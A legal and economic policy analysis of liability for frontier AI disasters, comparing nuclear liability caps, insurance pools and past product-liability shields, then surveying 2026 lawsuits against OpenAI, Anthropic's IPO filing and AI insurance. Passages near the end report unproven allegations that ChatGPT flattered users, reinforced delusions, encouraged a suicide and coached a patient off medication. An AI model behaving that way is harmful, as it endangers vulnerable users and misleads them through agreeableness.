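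|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $20 billion | nothing | nothing | $80 billion |
| Cap of $5 billion | $5 billion | nothing | nothing | $95 billion |
| Strict liability, compulsory insurance, $200 billion cap | $20 billion | $20 billion | nothing | $60 billion |
| Insurance plus a nuclear-style pool, $10 billion from each developer | $10 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion | $30 billion |
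| Shared residual liability | $20 billion | nothing | $80 billion | nothing |

Under Friedman's rule, each developer's share would depend on how risky it is. If the shares were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, B would owe $32 billion, C $24 billion, D $16 billion and E $8 billion. If E had only $5 billion, it would fail too, and either the victims or the remaining developers would lose another $3 billion.

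Friedman expects the threat of such a bill to make developers watch one another. Before the accident, A would not buy the $300 million precaution, because halving a 1% risk of losing $20 billion saves it only $100 million a year. But the precaution would also save its rivals $400 million a year, so they could profitably pay the remaining $200 million. No rival would do this alone, since even B would save only $160 million, but B and C together would save $280 million. The deal would be worthwhile for them if they could check that A took the precaution. Friedman suggests exempting such safety agreements from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

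One objection is that A might take more risks if its rivals have to pay. Friedman's main answer is to make A spend everything it has before anyone else contributes, so that it has as much to lose as it would under ordinary liability. He hesitates to insist on this, because a bankrupt developer might have been close to a safety breakthrough, or might sell its technology to a less careful owner. But if the others started paying once A had paid $10 billion, the precaution would save A $50 million a year instead of $100 million. Friedman would reduce this effect by treating the rivals' payments as loans that A must repay.

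The formula for dividing the bill needs more work. Friedman suggests using a developer's computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. These measure a developer's size but not its care, so a developer that improved its monitoring would still owe the same share. Trout finds the same fault in the nuclear indemnity fees.

Friedman also acknowledges that his rule has little effect unless courts find developers liable. Under negligence, neither A nor its rivals would owe anything if A had taken reasonable care.

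### Differences between nuclear power and AI

The table sets out nine differences and the parts of the nuclear model that each one undermines.

| Feature | Nuclear power | Frontier AI | Weakens the case for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment before a shield | Companies threatened to stop | Has grown without one | a cap |
| Licensing and inspection | Compulsory | No federal licence | a cap and pooling |
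| Recognising and tracing an accident | A known site and measurable radiation | Possibly several models and companies | exclusive liability and pooling |
| Number and wealth of firms | Owners of 95 reactors | A few developers, some very rich | a cap; pooling in part |
| Misuse by outsiders | Attackers must reach a guarded site | Users can attack from anywhere | exclusive liability |
| Copies beyond the owner's control | None | Open-weight models | exclusive liability and pooling |
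| Harm abroad | Treaties cover many countries | No liability treaty | all three |
| Losses at several firms at once | Unlikely | Plausible | pooling |
| Data for pricing | Fairly stable designs | Rapidly changing models | pooling with risk-based premiums |

In the 1950s, companies said they would not build reactors without protection from liability. AI developers have invested heavily without it, so the main historical argument for the nuclear cap does not apply to AI in general. It could apply to a particular kind of model if fear of liability kept it off the market.

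The Supreme Court upheld the cap partly because operators still had to follow strict licensing rules. The United States has no equivalent licence for training or releasing a frontier model. A cap for AI would therefore reduce one incentive to be careful without a strong regulator to compensate.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that the nuclear precedent shows caps can persuade companies to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily, and suggests that a federal body certify AI developers. But reactor operators did not adopt their standards voluntarily in exchange for a cap, because they needed a licence to operate.

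Trout's better reply is that insurers can do some of a regulator's work. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. But operators already had this insurance when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

A nuclear reactor has one licensed operator at a known address, whereas an AI disaster may involve a developer, a company that adapted its model, a customer and a criminal. Having so many parties strengthens the case for exclusive liability, because victims would not have to divide the blame among them. But it also makes the rule harder to apply, because someone must still show which developer's model was responsible. The blogger aashishreddy gives the example of a model that contributes to a biological attack through several intermediate steps. He suggests that developers disclose enough to reconstruct what happened,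 and that the law presume causation in some cases.

Tran doubts that any one party is a good target for all the claims. The companies that build products on top of frontier models are often too small to pay, while the original developer may have little control over those products. Legislators would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. Trout's criteria are a start, but an event that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe is much harder to identify than a release of radiation.

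Nuclear law supports making developers pay for misuse. Kierans and colleagues point out that reactor operators remain liable for harm by outsiders if they fail to provide adequate security. According to Tran, international nuclear conventions do not excuse operators from liability even for terrorism. However, an operator can defend a plant with fences and guards, while an AI developer may have to pick out a few criminals among millions of users.

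Exclusive liability can also protect people who deserve to pay. Germany and Austria raised this concern when European countries negotiated the Paris Convention, a 1960 treaty on nuclear liability. Trout and colleagues reply that the rule usually limits only whom victims can sue, so the developer could still try to recover what it paid from a careless customer or supplier.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case. If another company removed a model's safeguards and caused a disaster, exclusive liability would make the original developer pay for a copy it could not monitor or switch off. An exception for modified models would be fairer, but victims would again have to prove who had changed what. Trout's argument that developers can prevent harm most cheaply still applies to the decision whether to publish the weights. A pool would have a similar problem, because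 its members would be guaranteeing a model that none of them could recall.

**Harm in other countries.** Even nuclear treaties have gaps. Until the late 1980s, the Paris and Vienna Conventions operated independently, so an accident in a country that belonged to one did not automatically create liability for damage in a country that belonged to the other. Tran notes that China, which has a nuclear industry, belongs to neither.

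A single AI model can injure people in dozens of countries at once. An American liability cap would not bind a foreign court, so developers could still face unlimited claims abroad, and an American pool might be unable to collect from a foreign developer. The Paris Convention on nuclear liability requires at least €700 million of private cover, followed by further layers of public money. Tran also warns that an international insurance requirement for AI could exclude firms from poorer countries.

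Reactor owners can raise a $15 billion pool by contributing $158 million for each reactor. If five AI developers contributed equally, each would owe $3 billion to raise the same amount, or $20 billion to cover a $100 billion loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that a $20 billion bill would not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but could bankrupt many start-ups. The richest developers therefore least need a liability cap to survive.

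One advantage of a small pool is that its members can watch each other closely. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators realised that one company's accident could ruin the whole industry. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share good practice, and a company must belong to it to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer. The institute once got a utility's two top executives dismissed by passing its warnings to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Trout considers the institute one of the best examples of an industry regulating itself, but accepts that it depends partly on a regulator that can revoke licences.

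Companies that share a reputation may also cooperate to hide bad news. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended.

Pooling works badly if several members suffer losses at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models for more than 80% of AI deployments, and different developers' models may share weaknesses. Suppose the attackers in the five-developer example also used the same trick on B's model and caused another $100 billion of harm. If B had $50 billion, C, D and E would owe the remaining $130 billion.

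A single disaster could leave the pool's other members short of money. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years after Fukushima. AI developers could similarly lose customers and investors just as their payments to the pool became due. This strengthens the case for a public backstop above the pool, whereas a cap on liability would leave the shortfall with victims.

Reactor designs change slowly, which helps insurers estimate and price the risk. But Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months, so insurers can learn little about next year's models from last year's claims.

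Trout replies that insurers price rare disasters by studying how they might happen. In his case studies, insurers do fairly well with dangers they know about but cannot measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents, and badly with dangers they have not imagined, such as terrorism before September 11, 2001. AI developers have at least described many of the disasters they fear.

### Compulsory insurance without a cap on liability

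Trout's arguments about insurability and affordable premiums support a limit on the insurance that developers must buy, but they do not require a limit on what developers owe. If the law requires $20 billion of cover, the insurer pays at most $20 billion, whether or not the developer remains liable for losses above that amount. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the traditional tests of whether a risk is insurable, which include whether losses are random and how much the insurer knows compared with its customer. A cap on liability does little to help an insurer with either.

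The difference matters most for rich developers. Suppose a developer with $200 billion must carry $20 billion of insurance, and its premium reflects its precautions. A $300 million precaution would halve its 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. If the law also caps its liability at $20 billion, the precaution saves it only $100 million a year in premiums, so it doesn't buy it. Without the cap, the developer would have to pay the other $80 billion itself. The precaution then also saves it $400 million in expected losses, for a total of $500 million, so it buys it.

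The nuclear precedent provides a stronger case for compulsory insurance and pooling in AI than for a liability cap. The nuclear industry's pool has existed since the 1970s but has never had to pay. The United States has never had a private nuclear industry without a cap, so the precedent does not establish that even nuclear power needed one.

A pool probably needs to limit what each developer pays for other companies' accidents, because few companies would join if a rival's accident could cost them everything. The Price-Anderson Act also applies that limit to the owner of the reactor that failed. A law for AI could limit developers' contributions to the pool while leaving each of them fully liable for its own accidents.

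## What liability did to innovation in other industries

Economists cannot measure what difference the nuclear liability cap made, because there is no uncapped American nuclear industry to compare with the capped one. Other industries allow better comparisons, because liability rose or fell for some companies and not for others. Lawsuits drove useful products off the market in some of these industries and seem to have led companies to invent more in others.

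### Liability costs and research spending

The business scholar Michael Porter argued in 1990 that product liability in the United States was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". Three years later, the economists Viscusi and Moore published the first large test of that view. They compared big American manufacturers in the mid-1980s and found that those with higher liability insurance costs generally spent more on research. They estimated that liability costs, at their average level, increased the ratio of research spending to sales by 15%.

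Liability makes a new product more expensive to sell, but it also makes a safer design more valuable. The second effect seems to have been stronger for most firms, but the net effect on innovation became negative at very high liability costs.

This study is weak because it compares different firms at about the same time rather than tracking what happened when liability changed. Inventive firms may attract more lawsuits because their products are new, which would produce the same pattern. Viscusi also warned, in the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, that lawsuits especially burden products with uncertain risks and often block innovations that would reduce accidents. In an experiment he published in 1999, judges preferred older products with familiar dangers to new ones with uncertain dangers, even when the new ones were safer on average.

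### Caps on what doctors owe

Many American states have reduced liability by capping the damages that patients can receive for pain and suffering. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, compared medical-instrument patents from states with and without a cap between 1985 and 2005. A cap reduced patenting by about 14%, and most of the fall came after five years.

The proposed explanation is that doctors buy some equipment to avoid lawsuits. A surgeon who fears being sued has a reason to buy a device that helps deliver a baby whose head is stuck deep in the mother's pelvis. If a cap on damages reduces what the surgeon could owe, the device is worth less to the surgeon, and fewer people try to invent one. The results fit this explanation. Patents fell most in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and hardly at all in dentistry and optics. Patents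 for measuring instruments outside medicine did not fall.

The caps had no measurable effect on the most-cited fifth of patents, so the states may not have lost their best inventions. States also chose whether to adopt a cap, and those that did may have differed from the others in other ways. The study concerns the liability of doctors, who use devices, not the companies that make them. The closest equivalent in AI would be a law protecting businesses that use models, and such a law could reduce their demand for safer models.

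### Lawsuits against device makers

Until recently, no large-scale study had measured how patients' lawsuits against a company affect that company's own new products. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. Patients filed more than 215,000 cases against 16 of them. The study compared each company's applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, before, during and after the lawsuits.

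While a company was fighting lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely in any year to apply to sell a new device of that type. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. Competitors selling the same type of device also slowed down, though by less. But the companies kept introducing other types of device at the usual rate, their patenting did not slow, and applications recovered soon after the litigation ended.

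Some of the delay may come from the law of evidence. A company that redesigns a device during a lawsuit may help the plaintiff argue that the original was defective, so lawyers advise caution.

Reports of problems with devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also less likely to involve injury or death, and companies filed more safety patents. The lawsuits therefore delayed new products but made them safer, and the study does not calculate which effect mattered more to patients.

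A company whose device is failing might delay its next one even if nobody sued, so Galasso and Luo used a 2008 Supreme Court decision, *Riegel v. Medtronic*, which blocked most state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Lawsuits over those devices fell for a reason unrelated to how well they worked, and the results again linked litigation to fewer new products. The evidence is still narrow because only 28 of 2,089 device types in the data ever faced this kind of mass litigation.

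### The suppliers who left the implant market

The clearest case of liability suppressing useful products involves suppliers rather than manufacturers. In the 1980s, Vitek sold the leading artificial jaw joint in the United States. The FDA had approved it and surgeons liked it, but several years later the implants began to break up and damage patients' bones. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied one of the materials.

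According to Galasso and Luo's *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019), DuPont faced 651 lawsuits over Vitek's implants and won every one that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each implant contained five cents' worth of DuPont's material, so DuPont would have had to supply material for 800 million implants to make $40 million in sales to Vitek.

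Other suppliers saw that selling to implant makers could expose them to lawsuits, especially as litigation over silicone breast implants spread. DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they would not sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

A simple model explains why suppliers of implant materials did not just raise their prices. Suppose a material costs nothing to produce, and the most that device makers would pay for a unit is spread evenly between zero and $1. The supplier earns most by charging 50 cents, and half of the device makers buy. If each unit also brings 50 cents of expected legal costs, the best price is 75 cents and only a quarter buy. If the expected legal costs reach $1, no price is profitable and the supplier leaves the market. Giving up implants was easy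 for a company like DuPont, because almost all of its revenue came from other industries.

The study measured the effect on inventors using 46,645 American patents for medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It compared types of device that were mostly implants with other types, leaving out jaw and breast implants because patients might have lost confidence in them. After 1990, patenting of implants fell by 36% compared with other devices, and the gap widened as more suppliers left. Applications to the FDA for the highest-risk implants also fell.

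Several checks suggest that the loss of suppliers was an important cause. American implant makers cut back more than foreign ones, which could buy materials abroad more easily. The number of operations involving implants did not fall noticeably, so falling demand is a poor explanation. DuPont's own research on the materials did not decline, since the company still had its other customers.

Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost patients, hospitals and manufacturers at least $4.1 billion a year. This is the weakest number in the study because it does not fully subtract the injuries that some of those devices would have caused, as Vitek's once-celebrated jaw joint did.

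Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It lets suppliers of raw materials and parts get lawsuits dismissed early if they did not help design or make the implant and what they supplied was not defective. In the Act's first 18 years, suppliers invoked it in five cases and won them all. Patenting of implants recovered four or five years after the Act passed, but device makers had also found new suppliers and promised to cover their legal costs, so the Act may not explain the whole recovery.

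### Vaccines after 1986

Vaccines have large benefits that manufacturers do not capture, because they also protect people who do not buy them. In the early 1980s, some manufacturers stopped making the whooping cough vaccine because of lawsuits over it. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 limited manufacturers' liability and set up a no-fault fund for people injured by vaccines, financed by a tax on each dose.

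Supporters of a shield can most easily cite *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004), which found that policies meant to increase the use of existing vaccines led to 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new ones. The three policies were the 1986 Act, a recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and a decision by Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, to pay for flu vaccinations.

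These two policies raised demand without changing liability, so the 2.5-fold increase does not measure the effect of a liability shield. It shows that vaccine makers respond to higher expected profits, whether those come from more customers or fewer lawsuits. A government could get the same response by buying more vaccines, without limiting the right to sue.

The response was also limited. According to *Health Policy and Technological Change*, an earlier version of Finkelstein's paper, an extra $1 of yearly revenue from a vaccine led to 5 to 6 cents more investment in developing it. The money went into clinical trials of vaccines that companies could already make. Finkelstein found no increase in patents or in the early-stage research that produces new kinds of vaccine, and judged some of the extra trials socially wasteful.

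The Act also did not solve the industry's supply problems. Twenty years later, Salinsky and Werble (2006) were still examining periodic shortages and complaints that companies invested too little in new vaccines. They looked for causes in regulation, production costs, the size of the market and the prices buyers would pay.

### Small aircraft and the 18-year limit

American sales of small aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits, many of which concerned planes they had built decades earlier. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended their liability for most accidents once a plane was 18 years old.

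*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) calculates that aircraft manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and reduced sales of new planes by 90%. Pilots kept flying old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to build their own planes, which crash more often. If this is right, liability made flying more dangerous by making safer planes too expensive to buy.

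The estimate depends on how much of the collapse in sales was due to liability. Fuel prices, high interest rates and a large stock of used planes could also have put buyers off. Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, started again after the Act passed, but the industry never returned to its sales of the late 1970s. This suggests that lawsuits were only part of the problem.

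The Act also made it possible to study how owners and pilots behave once a manufacturer's liability ends and owners can no longer count on compensation from it after a crash. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) examined how accidents changed when planes reached the age limit. The chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post by Tabarrok on the blog Marginal Revolution. Manufacturers had built these planes long before and could not change them, so the improvement had to come from owners and pilots. Most of it came from modest changes in how much they flew and how they flew.

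This is a careful measurement of a narrow effect. It does not show whether manufacturers designed better or worse planes once they knew their liability would end after 18 years. It also concerns people who can reduce a risk to themselves, as pilots can by staying on the ground in bad weather. A patient in a hospital that loses its computers to an attack has no similar choice.

### What replaced the right to sue

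The shields differ in what they leave to an injured person and in what they demand of the protected company.

| Shield | Who benefits | What injured people have instead | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| State caps on damages | Mainly doctors and hospitals | Financial losses in full, but less for pain and suffering | None |
| Vaccine Act, 1986 | Vaccine makers | A no-fault fund | FDA licence |
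| Aircraft Act, 1994 | Makers of small planes over 18 years old | Claims against others, such as a careless mechanic | Official approval of the design, which the law required anyway |
| Section 230, 1996 | Internet platforms | A claim against the user who wrote the post | None |
| Biomaterials Act, 1998 | Suppliers of implant materials | A claim against the implant maker | The supplier stays out of the design and its material is sound |
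| *Riegel*, 2008 | Makers of the highest-risk medical devices | Usually nothing | The FDA's strictest approval |

Only the vaccine liability shield created a new source of compensation. The Biomaterials Act left patients with a claim against the implant maker, which is worth little if the maker goes bankrupt, as Vitek did. *Riegel* left injury prevention to the FDA, whose approval process does not compensate patients who are injured anyway.

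The aircraft Act does not apply to people who were not on board, an exception that matters for AI. If a falling plane destroys someone's house, the owner can still sue the manufacturer, however old the plane is. Congress restricted the right to sue only for people who had chosen to fly.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) offer a general argument for shields of this kind. They think product liability is often unwarranted where regulation is strong and customers readily stop buying dangerous products, partly because delivering $1 to a victim costs more than $1 in legal expenses on average. Vaccines and the highest-risk medical devices meet the regulatory condition fairly well. Customers' choices protect third parties much less than they protect the customers themselves.

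Section 230 requires less of companies than any of the other federal shields. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards, which gave platforms a reason not to review users' posts. Congress removed that reason the following year by protecting platforms whether or not they moderate, and courts soon extended the protection to a platform that had been slow to remove false posts after a complaint. Section 230 therefore shows that a shield meant to encourage care can also protect companies that take none. Its contribution to the growth of the internet is hard to separate from other causes because it applied to every American platform at once.

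### Which of these conditions apply to frontier AI

Liability did the most damage to innovation when it fell on a company that earned almost nothing from the risky product, knew little about it and could easily stop supplying it. It encouraged safer designs when the people who paid for accidents could help prevent them. Medical device makers, for example, could change the device, and doctors could choose a better one.

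A frontier AI developer resembles DuPont in some ways. It sells a general-purpose input to many industries, and some of its customers are start-ups that a single large judgment would bankrupt. If one of these start-ups built a medical chatbot that gave dangerous advice, and then went bankrupt, the patients would sue the developer instead. The developer might decide that medical customers bring in too little money to justify the lawsuits, and ban medical uses altogether. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen.

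The Biomaterials Act suggests a remedy for that case. A legislature could shield the developer from lawsuits over faults that the start-up introduced, while the start-up stayed liable and had to carry insurance. But the Act protects suppliers that take no part in designing the implant, whereas an AI developer designs and trains the model itself. The developer can also monitor how customers use a model on its servers, which DuPont could not do with the polymer in a patient's jaw implant. And when a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital, the victims have no insured manufacturer to sue instead.

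Models with published weights are more like old aircraft, because the developer cannot recall them and people may still be using them decades later. An age limit on liability for such models would make some sense. But the aircraft Act's limit does not cover claims for people who were not aboard, so if Congress copied the Act in full, a hospital attacked using such a model could still sue after the limit had passed.

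Vaccines are a poor comparison for frontier AI. Vaccine makers, unlike frontier AI developers, need a licence, and vaccine injuries are small and frequent enough for a tax on each dose to pay for them. A fund built for routine injuries would run out quickly after an attack that caused $100 billion in damage.

The studies also measure how companies respond when thousands of people sue over injuries that each cost thousands or perhaps millions of dollars. None of them measures how a company responds to a small chance of causing a catastrophe. They give some support to a narrow shield against routine claims in a field that developers might otherwise abandon, but almost none to a cap on damages for a disaster. DuPont stopped supplying makers of permanent implants while lawsuits against it were still pending. It won every case that reached trial, and a cap on damages would not have spared it the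 cost of defending them.

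## Whether lawsuits or missing insurance hold back AI releases

Liability drove DuPont out of implant materials. Evidence that it also holds back frontier AI would be a case in which a developer cancelled, delayed or narrowed a release, or kept it out of a sector, because it expected to pay damages. A case does not count if the developer acted for safety, cost or regulatory reasons, because a liability shield would not remove those reasons.

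A developer's reasons for withholding a model are hard to separate, because a model that could help a criminal attack hospitals is both dangerous and likely to attract lawsuits. The clearest test is whether the developer would have released the model if nobody could sue it and nothing else had changed. Even if it would have, a liability shield makes sense only if the release would do more good than harm, since liability is supposed to deter harmful releases.

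Companies' statements about their motives are weak evidence. A developer might blame a delay on lawsuits to win liability protection, or attribute it to safety concerns to look responsible. Contract terms and internal documents would be more reliable.

### Releases, delays and withdrawals

AI developers have grown without the clear federal protection from liability that internet platforms had. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, note the general view that Section 230 does not cover generative AI, because it protects what users say, not content that a company's own model helps produce.

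Anthropic has still grown rapidly. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. OpenAI was already facing dozens of private lawsuits when it began introducing autonomous agents in ChatGPT in October 2026. Revenue figures don't show whether lawsuits kept a company from launching some products or from growing even faster, but neither company has left its main market.

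Some decisions did hold products back or change them.

| Decision | Reason given or reported | Could expected damages explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from its consumer app, February 2026 | Critics had called it too agreeable | Possibly, since OpenAI already faced wrongful-death suits |
| Anthropic delays a model, April 2026 | Its hacking abilities | Possibly, since those abilities could also lead to lawsuits |
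| OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Protection for young users | Possibly, but OpenAI kept serving teenagers |
| Anthropic promises to pace training and deployment, November 2026 | Safety and human control | Anthropic did not mention damages |

GPT-4o is the closest example of a product withdrawn under legal pressure. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a group of product liability claims over the model's behaviour. Critics disliked the model's agreeableness, which was also a legal risk. Even if lawsuits hastened the withdrawal, OpenAI had an independent safety reason to replace the model, so the case is poor evidence for a liability shield.

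Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026 that slowing AI development by a year or two would give safety research time to catch up. After the company's shares began trading in November, he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe and under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The blogger thezvi, however, concludes from the company's share-offering document in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. If he is right, competition affects the timing of releases, and a liability shield would not change that competition.

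### Injury and wrongful-death suits

The table lists some of the main cases against OpenAI. Most of the details come from Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, a round-up published in November 2026. All the allegations are unproven.

| Case | Person harmed | Allegation | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | A 16-year-old user | ChatGPT encouraged his suicide | OpenAI denied liability and blamed misuse |
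| Greenwich, Connecticut | A user's mother | ChatGPT worsened the user's mental illness before he killed her and himself | Suit filed for negligence and wrongful death |
| Florida State University | A man killed in a mass shooting | ChatGPT enabled the attack | OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting |
| Gates | A user's husband | ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him | Suit filed in San Francisco, after prosecutors dropped charges against her |
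| Wan | A 31-year-old user with epilepsy | ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medicine | Suit filed; OpenAI had not yet answered in court |

OpenAI's defences focus on the parts of negligence law that are least settled for AI. In the Raine case, it argues that the teenager's misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to any harm. In the university shooting case, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Developers will expect to pay much less for their users' crimes if courts accept that argument, but more claims will be plausible if courts reject it. A single appeal court ruling could therefore change developers' expected costs more than another dozen complaints.

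Like the hospital attack, the Greenwich, Florida and Gates cases all involve harm to a third party. But in those cases the victim's side knows who the user was and that the user had consulted ChatGPT, while the hospital may know neither.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states shared lawyers and that their complaints contained long identical passages. The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had already sued in June, and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September. OpenAI replied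 that its protections for young people lead the industry.

The eight suits rely on consumer protection law. According to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, the central allegation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. A shield that covered only tort claims might not block these suits. The same legal strategy won $942 million from Meta, so the states' cases could cost OpenAI a great deal even if it won every lawsuit brought by bereaved families.

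Private lawyers filed five more complaints in the same week. Three came from Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, and one concerns the death of a 15-year-old. Moran also mentions a claim in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. That claim may be harder to win, because negligence law compensates people for injuries that have happened, not for a general increase in danger.

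The political mood does not suggest that developers can count on future protection. In October 2026, Jay Clayton, who heads the Trump administration's task force on advanced AI, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, 2026). The remark is not law, but a developer planning next year's releases would be unwise to ignore it.

### Settlements compared with revenue

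The largest known settlement in these cases came in a copyright suit, in which Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of training its models on pirated books. How much of a burden that is depends on the company's finances at the time one measures it.

| Anthropic's finances | Amount | Settlement as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, January to September 2025 | $2.5 billion | 60% |
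| Revenue, all of 2025 | $4.6 billion | 33% |
| Spending on computing, all of 2025 | $7.3 billion | 21% |
| Revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | 4.5% |

The settlement Anthropic agreed to equalled more than half of its revenue so far that year. It kept releasing models, and a year later it was bringing in the same amount about every eight days. Investors evidently expected such growth and were willing to pay for past legal mistakes in the meantime. A company with slower growth or less patient investors might have reacted differently.

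Copyright cases are a poor guide to lawsuits over physical harm. Anthropic itself obtained and copied the books, so the authors did not have to link their losses to the company through the actions of a criminal or a customer. American copyright law also lets courts award a set sum for each work without proof of financial loss. A family suing over a death has neither advantage. A shield against injury claims would not have reduced Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

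Much less is known about payments for physical harm. Schonander and MacCarthy wrote in June 2026 that one of the defamation and wrongful-death cases against AI companies had settled. Unless the amount is known, the settlement is weak evidence of how much developers fear these claims.

As a rough illustration, suppose a developer with Anthropic's revenue lost 100 wrongful-death suits in nine months and paid $10 million in each. The $1 billion total would be about 3% of its revenue. Punitive damages, lost customers and years of executives' time could make the true cost several times higher. Even so, the company would be more likely to change how its chatbot talks to suicidal teenagers than to stop selling it.

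### What Anthropic told its investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose the risks they face, so Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, is a rare public document in which a frontier developer discusses its own liability. Anthropic warned that people could sue it over harm caused by its models. In a passage quoted by National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, it added that a catastrophic incident might exceed what any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover.

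Anthropic warned investors that it might have to pay for harm without insurance, but it did not say that it would stop releasing models for that reason. The warning is also weaker evidence than it seems. Shareholders can sue over risks that a company failed to mention, so lawyers prefer to list too many. Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing deals with risks, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who says that such sprawling lists are common.

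Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public and another $26 billion from technology companies, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Unlike the nuclear companies of the 1950s, these investors paid for expansion after reading that protection might not exist.

The investors may have reasoned that they could lose only what they had invested, or that a catastrophe was too unlikely to affect the price. Either way, the lack of insurance did not stop the company from raising money.

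By the same figures, Anthropic could in principle pay for the $100 billion attack in the earlier examples. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Adding the $79 billion or so that it expected to keep from the public offering and $26 billion from the technology companies, then subtracting the $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within a year, leaves about $167 billion. However, Anthropic has promised suppliers about $895 billion in total, and in a bankruptcy they would compete with victims for whatever was left. A $20 billion liability cap would therefore reduce victims' compensation and the company's incentive to be careful far more than it would at a developer with only $20 billion to lose.

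*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed indemnities with no upper limit. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. A developer that gives one to a customer takes on legal risk to win the sale, whereas a company retreating from liability would avoid that risk. But an indemnity for business customers does not help third parties, and its cost depends on which claims it covers. A promise to pay for copyright suits would not show the developer's attitude to liability for physical injuries.

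### Insurance for developers

AI developers can buy the usual corporate policies, including general liability and cyber insurance, but they cannot buy enough cover for a very large loss caused by a model. The fullest account is *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times republished. It reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. A developer would need 2,000 policies of that size to cover a $100 billion attack.

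George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest developers want to buy billions of dollars of cover and can afford it. "It just doesn't exist on planet Earth," he said. Insurers that specialise in AI put the developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. But these insurers profit when companies worry about being uninsured, and their figures describe what developers could owe, not what they should expect to owe. The low limits on cover are better evidence that insurers consider the risk large, since an insurer that thought it modest would want to sell more.

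Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers. In October 2025, Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a "captive", an insurer owned by the business it covers, according to Asianet Newsable.

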